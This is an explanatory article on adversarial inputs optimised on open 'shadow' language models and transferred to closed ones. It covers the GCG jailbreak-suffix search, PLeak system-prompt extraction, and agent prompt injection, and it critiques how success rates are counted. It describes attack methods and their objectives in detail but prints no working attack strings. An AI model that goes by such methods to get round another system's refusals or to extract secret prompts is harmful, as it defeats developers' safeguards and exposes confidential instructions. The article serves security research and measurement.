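# Adversarial inputs optimised on a shadow model and when they transfer to a closed target

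## Shadow models, shadow data and the measurement of transfer

An adversarial input is an image, text or other input altered so that a machine-learning model responds in a way its developer did not intend. The direct way to find one is to optimise it on the model under attack, but the most common methods for this need the model's internal parameters, its weights. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually keep the weights to themselves. An attacker can still optimise the input on a model they control, called the shadow model (also "surrogate" or "substitute"), and send the result to the closed system, called the target. Transfer is the success of an input on a model, or on a secret, that it was not optimised for.

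Published transfer rates range from under 1% to 100%. The spread depends partly on how closely the shadow model and its data resembled the target and its data, and partly on how the researchers counted successful transfers.

### The attacker's position

A developer building a chatbot for a recipe website might rent a commercial language model and write a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the software places before each user's message. A competitor who wants to read the system prompt can send messages and read replies, but cannot see the prompt, the model's weights or the probabilities the model computes to produce a reply. Getting the application to reveal its instructions is called prompt leaking, and with a shadow model it takes three steps.

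1. Collect. The attacker gathers published system prompts from other cooking and household assistants. These form the shadow dataset: examples that resemble the secret.
2. Optimise. The attacker downloads an open model, places each collected prompt where the hidden one would stand, and searches for a single message that makes the model repeat every one of them.
3. Send. The message goes to the recipe site, which the attacker need not have contacted before.

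Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, built an attack on this plan, with only 16 prompts in the shadow dataset.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) treats an attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the particular case as independent. It studies prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in an email or document that the model will later read. Whether or not they have the model's weights, one attacker may know the user's exact task and the names of the files involved, while another may know only that the victim uses some kind of email assistant, and must find an instruction that works across many tasks.

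An attacker who sends one finished message relies on transfer alone. If the attacker instead reads the target's replies and revises the message, the attack is adaptive, and its success is weaker evidence of transfer.

### Tokens, loss and gradient

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it and repeats the step.

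The attacker has a desired output in mind, such as the text of a system prompt. The loss is a number that gets smaller as the model gives that output a higher probability. For an output of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ it is usually

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Pr(y_i \mid \text{all the text before } y_i).$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to the two tokens of an output, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22)/2, or about 0.46. An altered input that raises both probabilities to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.11.

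The gradient of the loss estimates, for each position in the input, how the loss would change if the input changed slightly there. Tokens are discrete, so text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and attackers use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, which they then test. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which a closed target doesn't expose, so this kind of attacker needs a shadow model.

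### From image classifiers to language models

Transfer was discovered in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained small networks on handwritten digits, searched for the smallest change to each test image that made a given network misread it, and showed the altered images to other networks. A network with different layer sizes, trained on the same data, misread 26.2% of the altered images. A network of the original shape, trained on a separate half of the data, misread 5.9%, slightly more than the 2–3% error rate produced by random noise of similar strength. Larger changes raised these rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new strength still caused errors below 3%. Between the two networks with the 26.2% rate, only 6.25% of the altered images transferred in the opposite direction.

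In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier hosted by MetaMind without using its training data. They sent it synthetic images and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. MetaMind's classifier then misread 84.24% of the images they had optimised on the substitute. In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the method beyond neural networks. Using 800 queries for each target and a logistic regression (one of the simplest classifiers) as the substitute, they got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. They also measured transfer between many pairs of models, as the share of inputs made to fool one model that another model also misclassifies. A deep neural network misclassified between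 0.82% and 38.27% of these inputs, depending on the technique that had produced them.

The high figures are a poor guide to how often attacks will transfer to chatbots, because the original attacks were easier in two ways. The substitute was trained on the target's own answers to make it resemble the target, whereas the attacker on the recipe site uses an open model unchanged and hopes it is similar enough. Any wrong label also counted as a success, while an attack that extracts a system prompt has to reproduce it word for word.

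The term "shadow model" comes from privacy research, where it had a different meaning. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) wanted to find out whether a given record, such as a patient's hospital stay, was in a target model's training data. They trained several shadow models on data with the same format as the target's and a similar distribution, but no records in common. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could train a classifier to recognise, from a model's output, whether a record was in its training set. They then applied this classifier to the target. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used only one shadow model and assumed that the shadow data came from the same underlying distribution as the target's.

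In that work, the shadow models are trained on the shadow dataset and supply labelled examples for a detector. In the attacks on language models, the shadow model stands in for the target while the attacker optimises an input. The attacker doesn't need to train anything, and the shadow dataset supplies secrets or tasks to practise on. Both lines of research assume that the shadow model and dataset resemble their real counterparts.

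### Two gaps

An input optimised in this way has two gaps to cross. The data gap lies between the shadow dataset and whatever the target holds: the recipe site's prompt is not among those the attacker collected. The model gap lies between the shadow model and the model that the site rents. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, draw nearly the same line. They call success on a new request to the same model intra-model transfer, and success on a different model inter-model transfer, whether the request is old or new. (Both of the comparisons by Szegedy and colleagues concern the model gap, since a change of training data there produced a different model and the test images stayed the same.)

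If the target differs from the shadow setup in both model and data, a failed transfer doesn't show which difference caused it. Hui and colleagues therefore varied them one at a time. When they changed the language model but kept the same collection of system prompts, the attack extracted between 63.4% and 100% of the prompts in full. When they changed the collection but kept the same model, it extracted between 23.3% and 99.6%. A badly chosen shadow dataset could thus reduce this attack's success more than a badly chosen shadow model. But all the models compared were open ones with six or seven billion parameters, and a large commercial model differs from these far more than they differ from one another.

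In symbols, the attacker looks for the input $x$ with the lowest average loss over the shadow dataset $D_s$ on the shadow model $S$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \frac{1}{|D_s|} \sum_{d \in D_s} \ell_S(x, d).$$

Here $\ell_S(x,d)$ is the loss when the shadow model receives $x$ together with the example $d$. What the attacker actually wants is a high value of

$$\Pr\big[\,J(T(\hat{x}, d^{*})) = 1\,\big],$$

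where $T$ is the target, $d^{*}$ is the data it holds, and $J$ is the scoring rule, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Putting $d^{*}$ in place of $D_s$ is the data gap, and putting $T$ in place of $S$ is the model gap.

The scoring rule has also replaced the loss, and the two can disagree even on the shadow model. Suppose a system prompt has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98. The loss is only about 0.02, but if the software draws each token at random according to its probability, it reproduces the prompt exactly only $0.98^{50}$ of the time, or 36%.

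### How the scoring changes the result

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and the choice of $J$ can change it greatly. For leaked prompts, the usual rules are exact match, where the recovered text equals the system prompt, and substring match, where it contains the whole prompt. Hui and colleagues report 87.1% by substring match and 32.7% by exact match for the same attack on Llama 2, using one collection of prompts.

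The measured transfer rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. An input that succeeds with probability $p$ each time succeeds at least once in $N$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. If an attacker's message succeeds 5% of the time against each of 100 applications, the attacker can expect to break about 40 of them in ten attempts on each, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. If the message instead always succeeds against five of the applications and never against the other 95, the average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but the attacker has broken only five after ten attempts on each.

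Hofer and colleagues found this difference on GPT-5, OpenAI's commercial model, using attacks that could query the model directly. Instructions fitted to a single task succeeded in 4.5% of trials, and instructions meant for many tasks succeeded in 4.7%. When a case counted as broken if at least one of four independent runs succeeded, the rates were roughly 14% and 30%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that mixed the two rules. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and 31% for a rival. They counted their own method as successful on a request if the best of 392 sampled replies passed, but gave the rival a single reply. With 392 attempts, a method that has a 1% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least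 once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model with no attack, 50 times each at a very random setting. At least one reply passed for 83% of the requests, so an attack that reports its best of 50 should have to beat that rate.

The right rule depends on how often the attacker can retry. An attacker trying to steal a system prompt can send repeated messages, although Hui and colleagues point out that the attacker gets no confirmation of which reply is the real prompt. By contrast, an instruction in an email may be read only once.

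Researchers measuring transfer must also choose whether to send the target every input or only those that worked on the shadow model. Suppose an attacker optimises 100 inputs and 25 of them work on the shadow model. Ten of those 25 also work on the target, as do three of the remaining 75. The transfer rate is 13% over all inputs and 40% over the selected ones. The 13% rate describes the optimisation method as a whole. For an attacker who first tests inputs on the shadow model, which requires no contact with the target, the 40% rate is more relevant.

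Comparing a success rate measured on all test cases with one measured on a selected subset can give a misleading picture of transfer. Hofer and colleagues optimised injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, where one version of the attack succeeded in 24.1% of trials over all 80 test cases. For the transfer test they kept only the cases with some success on that model, which raised its rate to 47.5%. On the same subset, the rate on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, was 36.0%, so transfer reduced the success rate by about a quarter. Comparing 36.0% with 24.1% would wrongly suggest that the injections worked better on Qwen3-32B than on the model they were optimised on.

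Ball and colleagues rightly exclude from their transfer plots the requests that a model already answers without any adversarial text, because each of these would count as a transfer whatever the attacker had appended.

Jailbreak studies often use another language model to judge whether a reply counts as a success, and this judge makes mistakes. If it recognises a share $t$ of the real successes and wrongly passes a share $f$ of the failures, a true success rate $\alpha$ is measured on average as $t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$. At the low true rates common on closed targets, the second term can be much larger than the first. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true rate of 1% is measured as nearly 6%. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsense strings make this worse, because they can confuse a model into giving rambling replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. Tests on agents, which are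 models that act through tools such as email, can produce the final score without a judge, because the software can check whether the message was sent or the money was moved.

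## Suffixes optimised on Vicuna and tried on GPT-4, PaLM-2 and Claude 2

The best-known transfer figures for language models come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which optimised adversarial suffixes on small open models and tried them as jailbreaks on commercial chatbots. An adversarial suffix is a short, usually meaningless string that the attacker appends to a request. The main shadow models were two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot trained on replies from ChatGPT. The paper reported success rates of 87.9% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. The four rates do not all measure the same thing, and most later tests found much less transfer.

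### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou and colleagues optimised the suffix to make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task, which both agrees to the request and repeats it. Because each token depends on those before it, a reply that opens this way usually goes on to comply. They did not target a complete harmful text because it would fit only one request, and the model might be more likely to answer in other words. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be too weak, since a suffix that swapped the request for a harmless one would also produce it.

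The loss $L$ follows the earlier formula, but adds up the terms for the tokens of the opening line instead of averaging them.

The suffix had 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one of them, far too many to test one by one. Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), the method that Zou and colleagues introduced, estimates the effect of every swap and tests only a few hundred. The estimate relies on the fact that a model first converts each token $v$ into a list of numbers, its embedding $E_v$. If position $i$ of the suffix holds token $u$, the loss after replacing $u$ with $v$ is roughly

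$$L + g_i \cdot (E_v - E_u),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. One computation yields $g_i$ for all 20 positions. This is a linear estimate: it assumes that the loss keeps changing at its present rate all the way from the old embedding to the new one.

At each step, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss at each position, giving 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model to compute the true loss for each, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps.

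A toy example shows why the last check matters. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, $(a, b)$, the current token sits at $(0, 0)$, and the loss with the other 19 tokens held fixed is

$$L(a,b) = 1 + (a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2.$$

The loss is now 3 and the gradient is $(-2, -2)$, so the linear estimate for a new token is $3 - 2a - 2b$.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
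| P | (2.0, −0.7) | 0.40 | 4.89 |
| Q | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| R | (0.2, 0.3) | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| S | (−0.5, 0.2) | 3.60 | 3.89 |

An attacker who trusted the estimate would choose P. This would raise the loss from 3 to 4.89, because P lies well outside the region where the estimate is accurate. GCG with a shortlist of three would discard S, compute the true loss of the other candidates and choose Q.

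Like GCG, AutoPrompt (2020) uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then chooses by true loss, but it considers swaps at only one position, fixed in advance. This small difference matters on a model that is harder to attack. When Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's open chatbot, GCG succeeded on 88% of them and AutoPrompt on 36%, with the same number of loss computations per step. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 100% and AutoPrompt on 96%.

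### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix optimised for one request on one model may depend on accidents of either. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for a single suffix $s$ with a low total loss over 25 requests $x_j$ and several models $m$:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s} \sum_{m} \sum_{j} L_m(x_j, s).$$

They added up the gradients in the same way, after limiting each to unit length so that no single request dominated the shortlist. They began with one request and added the next only once the suffix worked on those before it, because optimising over all 25 from the start gave worse results. Gradients from two models can be added only if the models share a tokeniser, so that each entry refers to the same token in both. Vicuna and Guanaco, the other family of open chatbots they used, share one.

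The 25 requests address the data gap, and the extra models address the model gap. On open models, the data gap was small. A suffix optimised on the smaller Vicuna worked on 98% of 100 new requests, and one optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%. Even suffixes optimised for a single request often work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 such suffixes, optimised on a small Gemma 2 model and tried on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, though their strength varied widely.

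The word "universal" in the title of the 2023 paper refers to this ability to work on many requests, not on many models.

### What the four figures count

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes. They optimised two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, from different random seeds, and the third on those models together with Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They also joined the three into one long suffix. They then sent each target 388 requests that had played no part in the optimisation. Their table of results reads as follows, in per cent:

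| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

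The 66% for PaLM-2 and the 2.1% for Claude 2 come from the last row, where a request counts as broken if at least one of the four suffixes works on it. The 87.9% and 53.6% for the OpenAI models match no row. The nearest values are 86.6% and 46.9%, also in the last row, and the paper's introduction gives a third figure, "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The headline rates are also attributed in the text to suffixes optimised on the two Vicuna models, but the last row includes a suffix optimised using Guanaco. With Vicuna alone, the rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about 34%. Even these rates are slightly inflated, because Zou and colleagues picked the better of two suffixes after seeing how each did on the target.

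PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail than the other commercial models. Their settings were meant to make replies repeatable, while PaLM-2's replies were sampled randomly, and Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of eight complied. With four suffixes, that allows up to 32 replies per request. If each reply had the same independent chance of complying, 3.3% would be enough to produce the 66% success rate. The real average was probably higher, since PaLM-2 would comply with some requests more often than others, but the table cannot show that it was more vulnerable than GPT-4.

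The first two rows matter most for GPT-4, which complied with 8.0% of the requests without a suffix and 13.1% when asked to begin with "Sure, here's". The better Vicuna suffix added about 21 percentage points to the 13.1% rate. On Claude 2, the final rate is eight requests out of 388, compared with none without a suffix. The paper's striking example of Claude 2 complying is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because it also needed a hand-made word game, placed before the suffix, that replaced key terms of the request.

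The scoring rule is also not entirely clear. Zou and colleagues say they counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, using human judgement where necessary. Researchers who later repeated the work say the original study used an automatic rule that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a success. Such a rule would also count irrelevant replies and refusals worded differently.

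### Repeating the experiment on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, optimised new suffixes on Vicuna-7B, on both Vicuna models, and on the Vicuna and Guanaco models together. They made three suffixes in each case and tried them on 13 open models. They used Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels replies as harmful or harmless, to score the replies, and reported the rise in the success rate over the request alone. Suffixes from some of these sources worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average rise was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta. The test used the same 25 requests as the optimisation, so the change of model alone was enough to make the attack fail.

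Meade and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a chatbot to refuse. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example replies. In preference optimisation, the developer trains it to favour the better of several possible replies, according to human or automatic ratings. Of the models they studied, only the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models had gone through preference optimisation for safety.

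Refusal rates do not explain the contrast, because a model can evidently learn to refuse plain requests without learning to resist suffixes. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on conversations that included replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of unsafe requests, the resulting imitation gave harmful replies only 0.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the preference-optimised Starling-7B-beta. But GCG broke the imitation within its first few steps, while Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling were much slower and harder to attack, even when GCG targeted them directly.

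Preference optimisation does not fully explain why some models resist transfer, however. OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human preferences, and GPT-3.5 was the easiest target. OpenChat-3.5-7B, the one fine-tuned model that stood out for resisting transfer, may have been protected by its long safety-minded system prompt, which Llama 2 and Starling also received. Gemma resisted without a system prompt. The developers of the preference-optimised models may also simply have put more work into safety.

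Some attacks fail because the search did not find a suffix that works even on the shadow model. When Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat together, two of them drew no harmful reply from either model. Testing such suffixes on a closed target reveals little about transfer. Results for direct attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat also vary greatly. A single suffix worked on 84% of new requests in the 2023 experiment, and later groups measured 39% and 87% with their own requests and judges. A transfer rate based on one or two suffixes is subject to all this variation, which is why Meade and colleagues ask researchers to report how many runs they made.

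Meade and colleagues also reproduced part of the original result. Using the refusal-phrase rule and the original settings, they got rates close to the published ones on four open models. They also saw transfer to GPT-3.5, but little to GPT-4. They say their findings are compatible with the 2023 data and contradict only the claim that the suffixes transfer reliably. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), uses milder wording than the first title and calls the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

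The suffixes transferred much better to new requests than to new models. Those that worked on a fine-tuned model for the 25 original requests mostly worked on that model for new ones too, including requests for hate speech, which the optimisation had not covered.

### More suffixes per request

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B failed to transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, even though the two share a base model and so have the same architecture and vocabulary. A suffix optimised on Vicuna worked on none of 100 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and neither did any of 88 suffixes saved from the same search. The requests were hard, since earlier attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat had failed on 56 of them, but a suffix optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself worked on 39%. In the other direction, one suffix from Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 3% of the requests to Vicuna, and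 for 19%, at least one of 257 suffixes worked. Liao and Sun suspect that later training made the two models differ, since Vicuna only learned to imitate ChatGPT's replies while Meta put Llama-2-Chat through repeated adversarial testing and reinforcement learning.

Liao and Sun's main criticism of GCG is that it keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, which they show is a poor predictor of whether the attack will work. The loss covers the whole opening line, but whether the reply begins as a refusal depends on the first token. Suppose the opening line has 20 tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99. The average loss per token is only 0.16, yet the model will begin with the desired token only one time in twenty. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss suffix for each request worked on 20% of 30 requests. When Liao and Sun tried every suffix that the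 search had tested, at least one worked on 77% of the requests.

Suffixes with a low loss may even generalise poorly. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defences, tested 15 suffixes from five open models on requests they had not been optimised for. Those with a loss of 1.5 or more succeeded 71.3% of the time, and those with a low loss 46.3%. This may be because a long search fits the suffix too closely to its original request. But 15 suffixes is a small sample, and the pattern could also arise because the models they came from differ in how easily they can be jailbroken. Ball and colleagues found a more direct predictor in how strongly a suffix pushes the model's internal state away from refusal.

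Liao and Sun then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on successful suffixes so that it could write new ones for any request. They report 99% success on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, meaning that at least one of 200 suffixes worked for nearly every request. In the same experiment, they tested ordinary GCG with one suffix optimised on the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, as in 2023. Its success rate was 6% on a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 12% on the January 2024 version and 0% on GPT-4.

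The corresponding rates in 2023 were 47.4% and 29.1%. Several differences could explain the drop. Liao and Sun applied four automatic judges and checked the successes by hand, and their 50 requests came from the hard set. They also tested a newer version of GPT-4, and OpenAI had already seen the attack, because Zou and colleagues shared their results with the companies before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. With only 50 requests, a rate of 6% means three successes, so a true rate of several per cent could easily have produced none on GPT-4 by chance.

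### A different shadow model

The choice of shadow model may matter as much as the number of suffixes. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, compared Llama-2-Chat-7B with Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model from the French company Mistral. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the request. These are their results for ordinary GCG, in per cent:

| Target | Optimised on Llama-2-Chat-7B | Optimised on Mixtral-8x7B |
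|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, version 0613 | 40 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, version 1106 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5, version 0125 | 82 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | 15 | 5 |

Llama-2-Chat was the better source of suffixes for every target. Wang and colleagues conclude that suffixes which break a well-defended model transfer better. This is a guess, because they compared two shadow models that also differ in size, design and developer. Liao and Sun's figures are consistent with it, since a suffix from Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 34% of requests to the smaller Mistral-7B and one from Vicuna worked on 10%. Meade and colleagues, however, found that optimising on preference-optimised models did not lead to consistent transfer to other open models.

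Wang and colleagues give GCG's success rate on closed models "such as GPT-4" as 42.7%, which is the average of these twelve rates. The average is 61% for the eight GPT-3.5 entries and 6% for the four GPT-4 and Gemini Pro entries. Rates also varied between versions of GPT-3.5, from 40% to 99% with the same shadow model. The 99% is reported without a rate for the same requests with no suffix, so the suffix may account for only part of it.

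Their own method, AttnGCG, adds a second term to the loss. When a language model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. The extra term rewards suffixes that get more attention, leaving less for the request and the system prompt. This raised the average transfer rate by 2.8 percentage points, a small effect compared with that of the choice of shadow model or target.

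### Did Vicuna's training on ChatGPT help?

Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes worked more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. In image recognition, adversarial inputs often transfer better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. Papernot and colleagues had used this effect deliberately by training a substitute on their target's answers. If the same effect applied here, Vicuna would have been an unusually good shadow model for GPT-3.5, and Claude 2's low rate would not prove that it was more resistant to attack. Zou and colleagues wrote that the proper test would be to train similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether the rates rose.

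The paper's results only partly support this explanation. The Vicuna suffixes did no better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, although this might reflect training that the two OpenAI models share. They also reached a 31.7% success rate on PaLM-2, helped by the extra replies. On Claude 1, adding Guanaco to the optimisation raised the rate from 2.6% to 37.6%. Vicuna's training cannot explain that increase, because both sets of suffixes were optimised on Vicuna.

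Meade and colleagues ran a related test, although they did not design it as one. They optimised suffixes on 21 models and groups of models, including an imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Apart from Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, even the best of these gave almost no transfer to that model. Training on a target's replies was therefore not enough to make a useful shadow model, at least for a target that GCG can seldom break directly. Wang and colleagues showed that such training is not necessary either, since their better source for GPT-3.5 was Llama-2-Chat, which Meta did not build to imitate ChatGPT. ChatGPT's replies may still have given Vicuna some advantage, but nobody has measured it cleanly.

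### What the 2023 result established

Earlier automatic searches had struggled to break chatbots trained to refuse, even with access to their weights. Zou and colleagues succeeded, and found that suffixes optimised on small open models sometimes worked on commercial systems whose weights the attacker never saw. Later tests that used stricter judges also found transfer to GPT-3.5. The evidence for GPT-4 is weaker. Later tests found success rates of 0% to 3%, which could mean that the 2023 scoring was too generous or that OpenAI had since repaired the model.

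The data never showed that a suffix optimised on one model would generally work on another, though many readers took the result to mean this. The high figures combined several suffixes, most of the test models came from a time when developers had done little to train against such attacks, and the rates on Claude 2 were already close to zero.

The low transfer rates do not show that the models resist adversarial inputs in general. Claude 2's 2.1% rate comes from tests of four particular suffixes, and Zou and colleagues noted that a content filter in the chat interface seemed to block some requests before they reached the model. Meade and colleagues show that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to the models they tested, but they explicitly leave open that such suffixes exist. Other methods may also succeed where an already optimised suffix fails. One member of the 2023 team reworded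 the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

Success rates have stayed low for GCG strings sent unchanged to newer commercial models. Wang and colleagues measured 0.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024, and Hofer and colleagues found less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they used such strings for prompt injection.

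## Leaking secret system prompts with a shadow dataset

Extracting a system prompt is often easier than jailbreaking a model with a suffix, which has to overcome the model's training to refuse. The system prompt is already in the model's input, so the model only has to repeat it, and sometimes asking is enough. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried queries from online security communities on 1,200 deployed applications, and more than 80% leaked their prompts.

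PLeak, the attack that Hui and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the hand-written request with an optimised one. It depends on its shadow dataset more than the jailbreak experiments depended on their 25 requests. A jailbreak attacker knows the forbidden question and can optimise on it directly, but a PLeak attacker doesn't know the system prompt they are trying to extract. The data gap is therefore always present, even if the attacker has downloaded the same model that the application runs on.

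### The objective

PLeak searches for a query $q$ that makes the shadow model $S$ repeat every prompt $p$ in the shadow dataset $D_s$. If $p$ has the tokens $p_1, \dots, p_{|p|}$, the search looks for

$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_{q} \; \frac{1}{|D_s|} \sum_{p \in D_s} \frac{1}{|p|} \sum_{i=1}^{|p|} \ln \Pr_S\big(p_i \mid p,\, q,\, p_1, \dots, p_{i-1}\big).$$

This is the general formula for optimising on a shadow dataset, with the sign reversed and the desired output set to the prompt itself. The prompt appears twice in the last term. It first appears at the start of the input, where a developer would put it, followed by the query. It then appears as the tokens $p_1, \dots, p_{i-1}$, which are the part the model has repeated so far.

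The factor $1/|p|$ keeps long prompts from dominating the search. Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.6 in a 200-token shadow prompt and 0.2 in a 20-token one. Without the factor, the long prompt contributes about 102 to the total loss and the short one about 32, so the search would mostly improve the prompt that the model already repeats better. With the factor, the contributions are 0.51 and 1.61.

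Because of the factor, the objective also doesn't reflect how much harder long prompts are to recover. At a loss of 0.02 per token, it scores a 20-token prompt and a 200-token prompt equally, but random sampling reproduces the whole prompt 67% of the time for the shorter one and 2% of the time for the longer one.

### Word for word

Many different harmful answers count as a successful jailbreak, which is why Zou and colleagues could aim for an agreeable opening line and leave the rest to the model. Hui and colleagues argue that prompt leaking is a much stricter goal, because the attacker has to recover one specific text in full. When they took earlier jailbreaking searches and changed only the objective, the attacks performed badly, especially on real applications.

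Leaking is easier in another respect, because the secret prompt is already in the model's context and language models are good at copying earlier text. The query has to start the copying and keep it going to the end, and this behaviour could in principle be the same whatever the prompt contains. A query that relies only on this behaviour should work on secrets that the attacker has never seen.

The strict scoring rules can also miss real leaks. Suppose the recipe site's prompt includes "Never recommend raw eggs to pregnant users" and the reply has "suggest" in place of "recommend". The reply is just as useful to a competitor, but the attempt fails under both exact match and substring match. Similarity scores give partial credit, but they can overrate a reply. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several in *LeakAgent*, including scores that compare the meaning of two texts, and found that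 they rated replies too highly when only part of the reply resembled the secret.

### Opening tokens first

PLeak first searches for a query that makes the shadow model produce the opening tokens of each shadow prompt. It then extends the target in stages until it covers the full prompt. At each stage it uses gradients to choose token swaps, much as GCG does.

A made-up example shows why this order can help. A prompt has 100 tokens, and after a certain query the model gives the first token a probability of only 0.01 and each later token 0.95, once the earlier ones are in place. If the software always chooses the most probable token, only the first token's low probability prevents the leak. Raising it to 0.6 makes the model repeat the whole prompt, while raising the other 99 probabilities to 0.99 doesn't change the output.

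| Stretch that the loss covers | Drop in loss from fixing the first token | Drop in loss from polishing the later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tokens | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| First 10 tokens | 0.409 | 0.037 |

Scoring only the first ten tokens makes the useful change count eleven times as much, whereas scoring the full prompt does not favour it. Liao and Sun had criticised GCG's loss on similar grounds, since the first token largely decides whether a reply begins as a refusal.

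The search can still stop at a string that no single token swap would improve, even though quite different strings would do far better. According to *Exploring PLeak*, the security company Trend Micro's account of running the attack, the search starts from a random string and replaces one token at a time until the loss stops improving. Trend Micro therefore repeated it with several string lengths and random starting points.

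### Results with the same model on both sides

The first tests used open models released between 2021 and 2023, including GPT-J, Falcon and Llama 2. When the shadow model and the target were the same, PLeak recovered 82.3% of the system prompts exactly, on average.

This is close to a best case for the attacker, because there was no gap between the shadow and target models and only a small gap between their data. The program that Hui and colleagues released has separate settings for the shadow model and the target model but only one for the dataset, so a standard run optimises the query on prompts from the same collection as the secret ones. Its sample command searches for a 12-token query with Llama as both the shadow and the target model, using 16 prompts from a collection called Financial. The attacker therefore has 16 prompts similar to the secret one, though not the secret itself.

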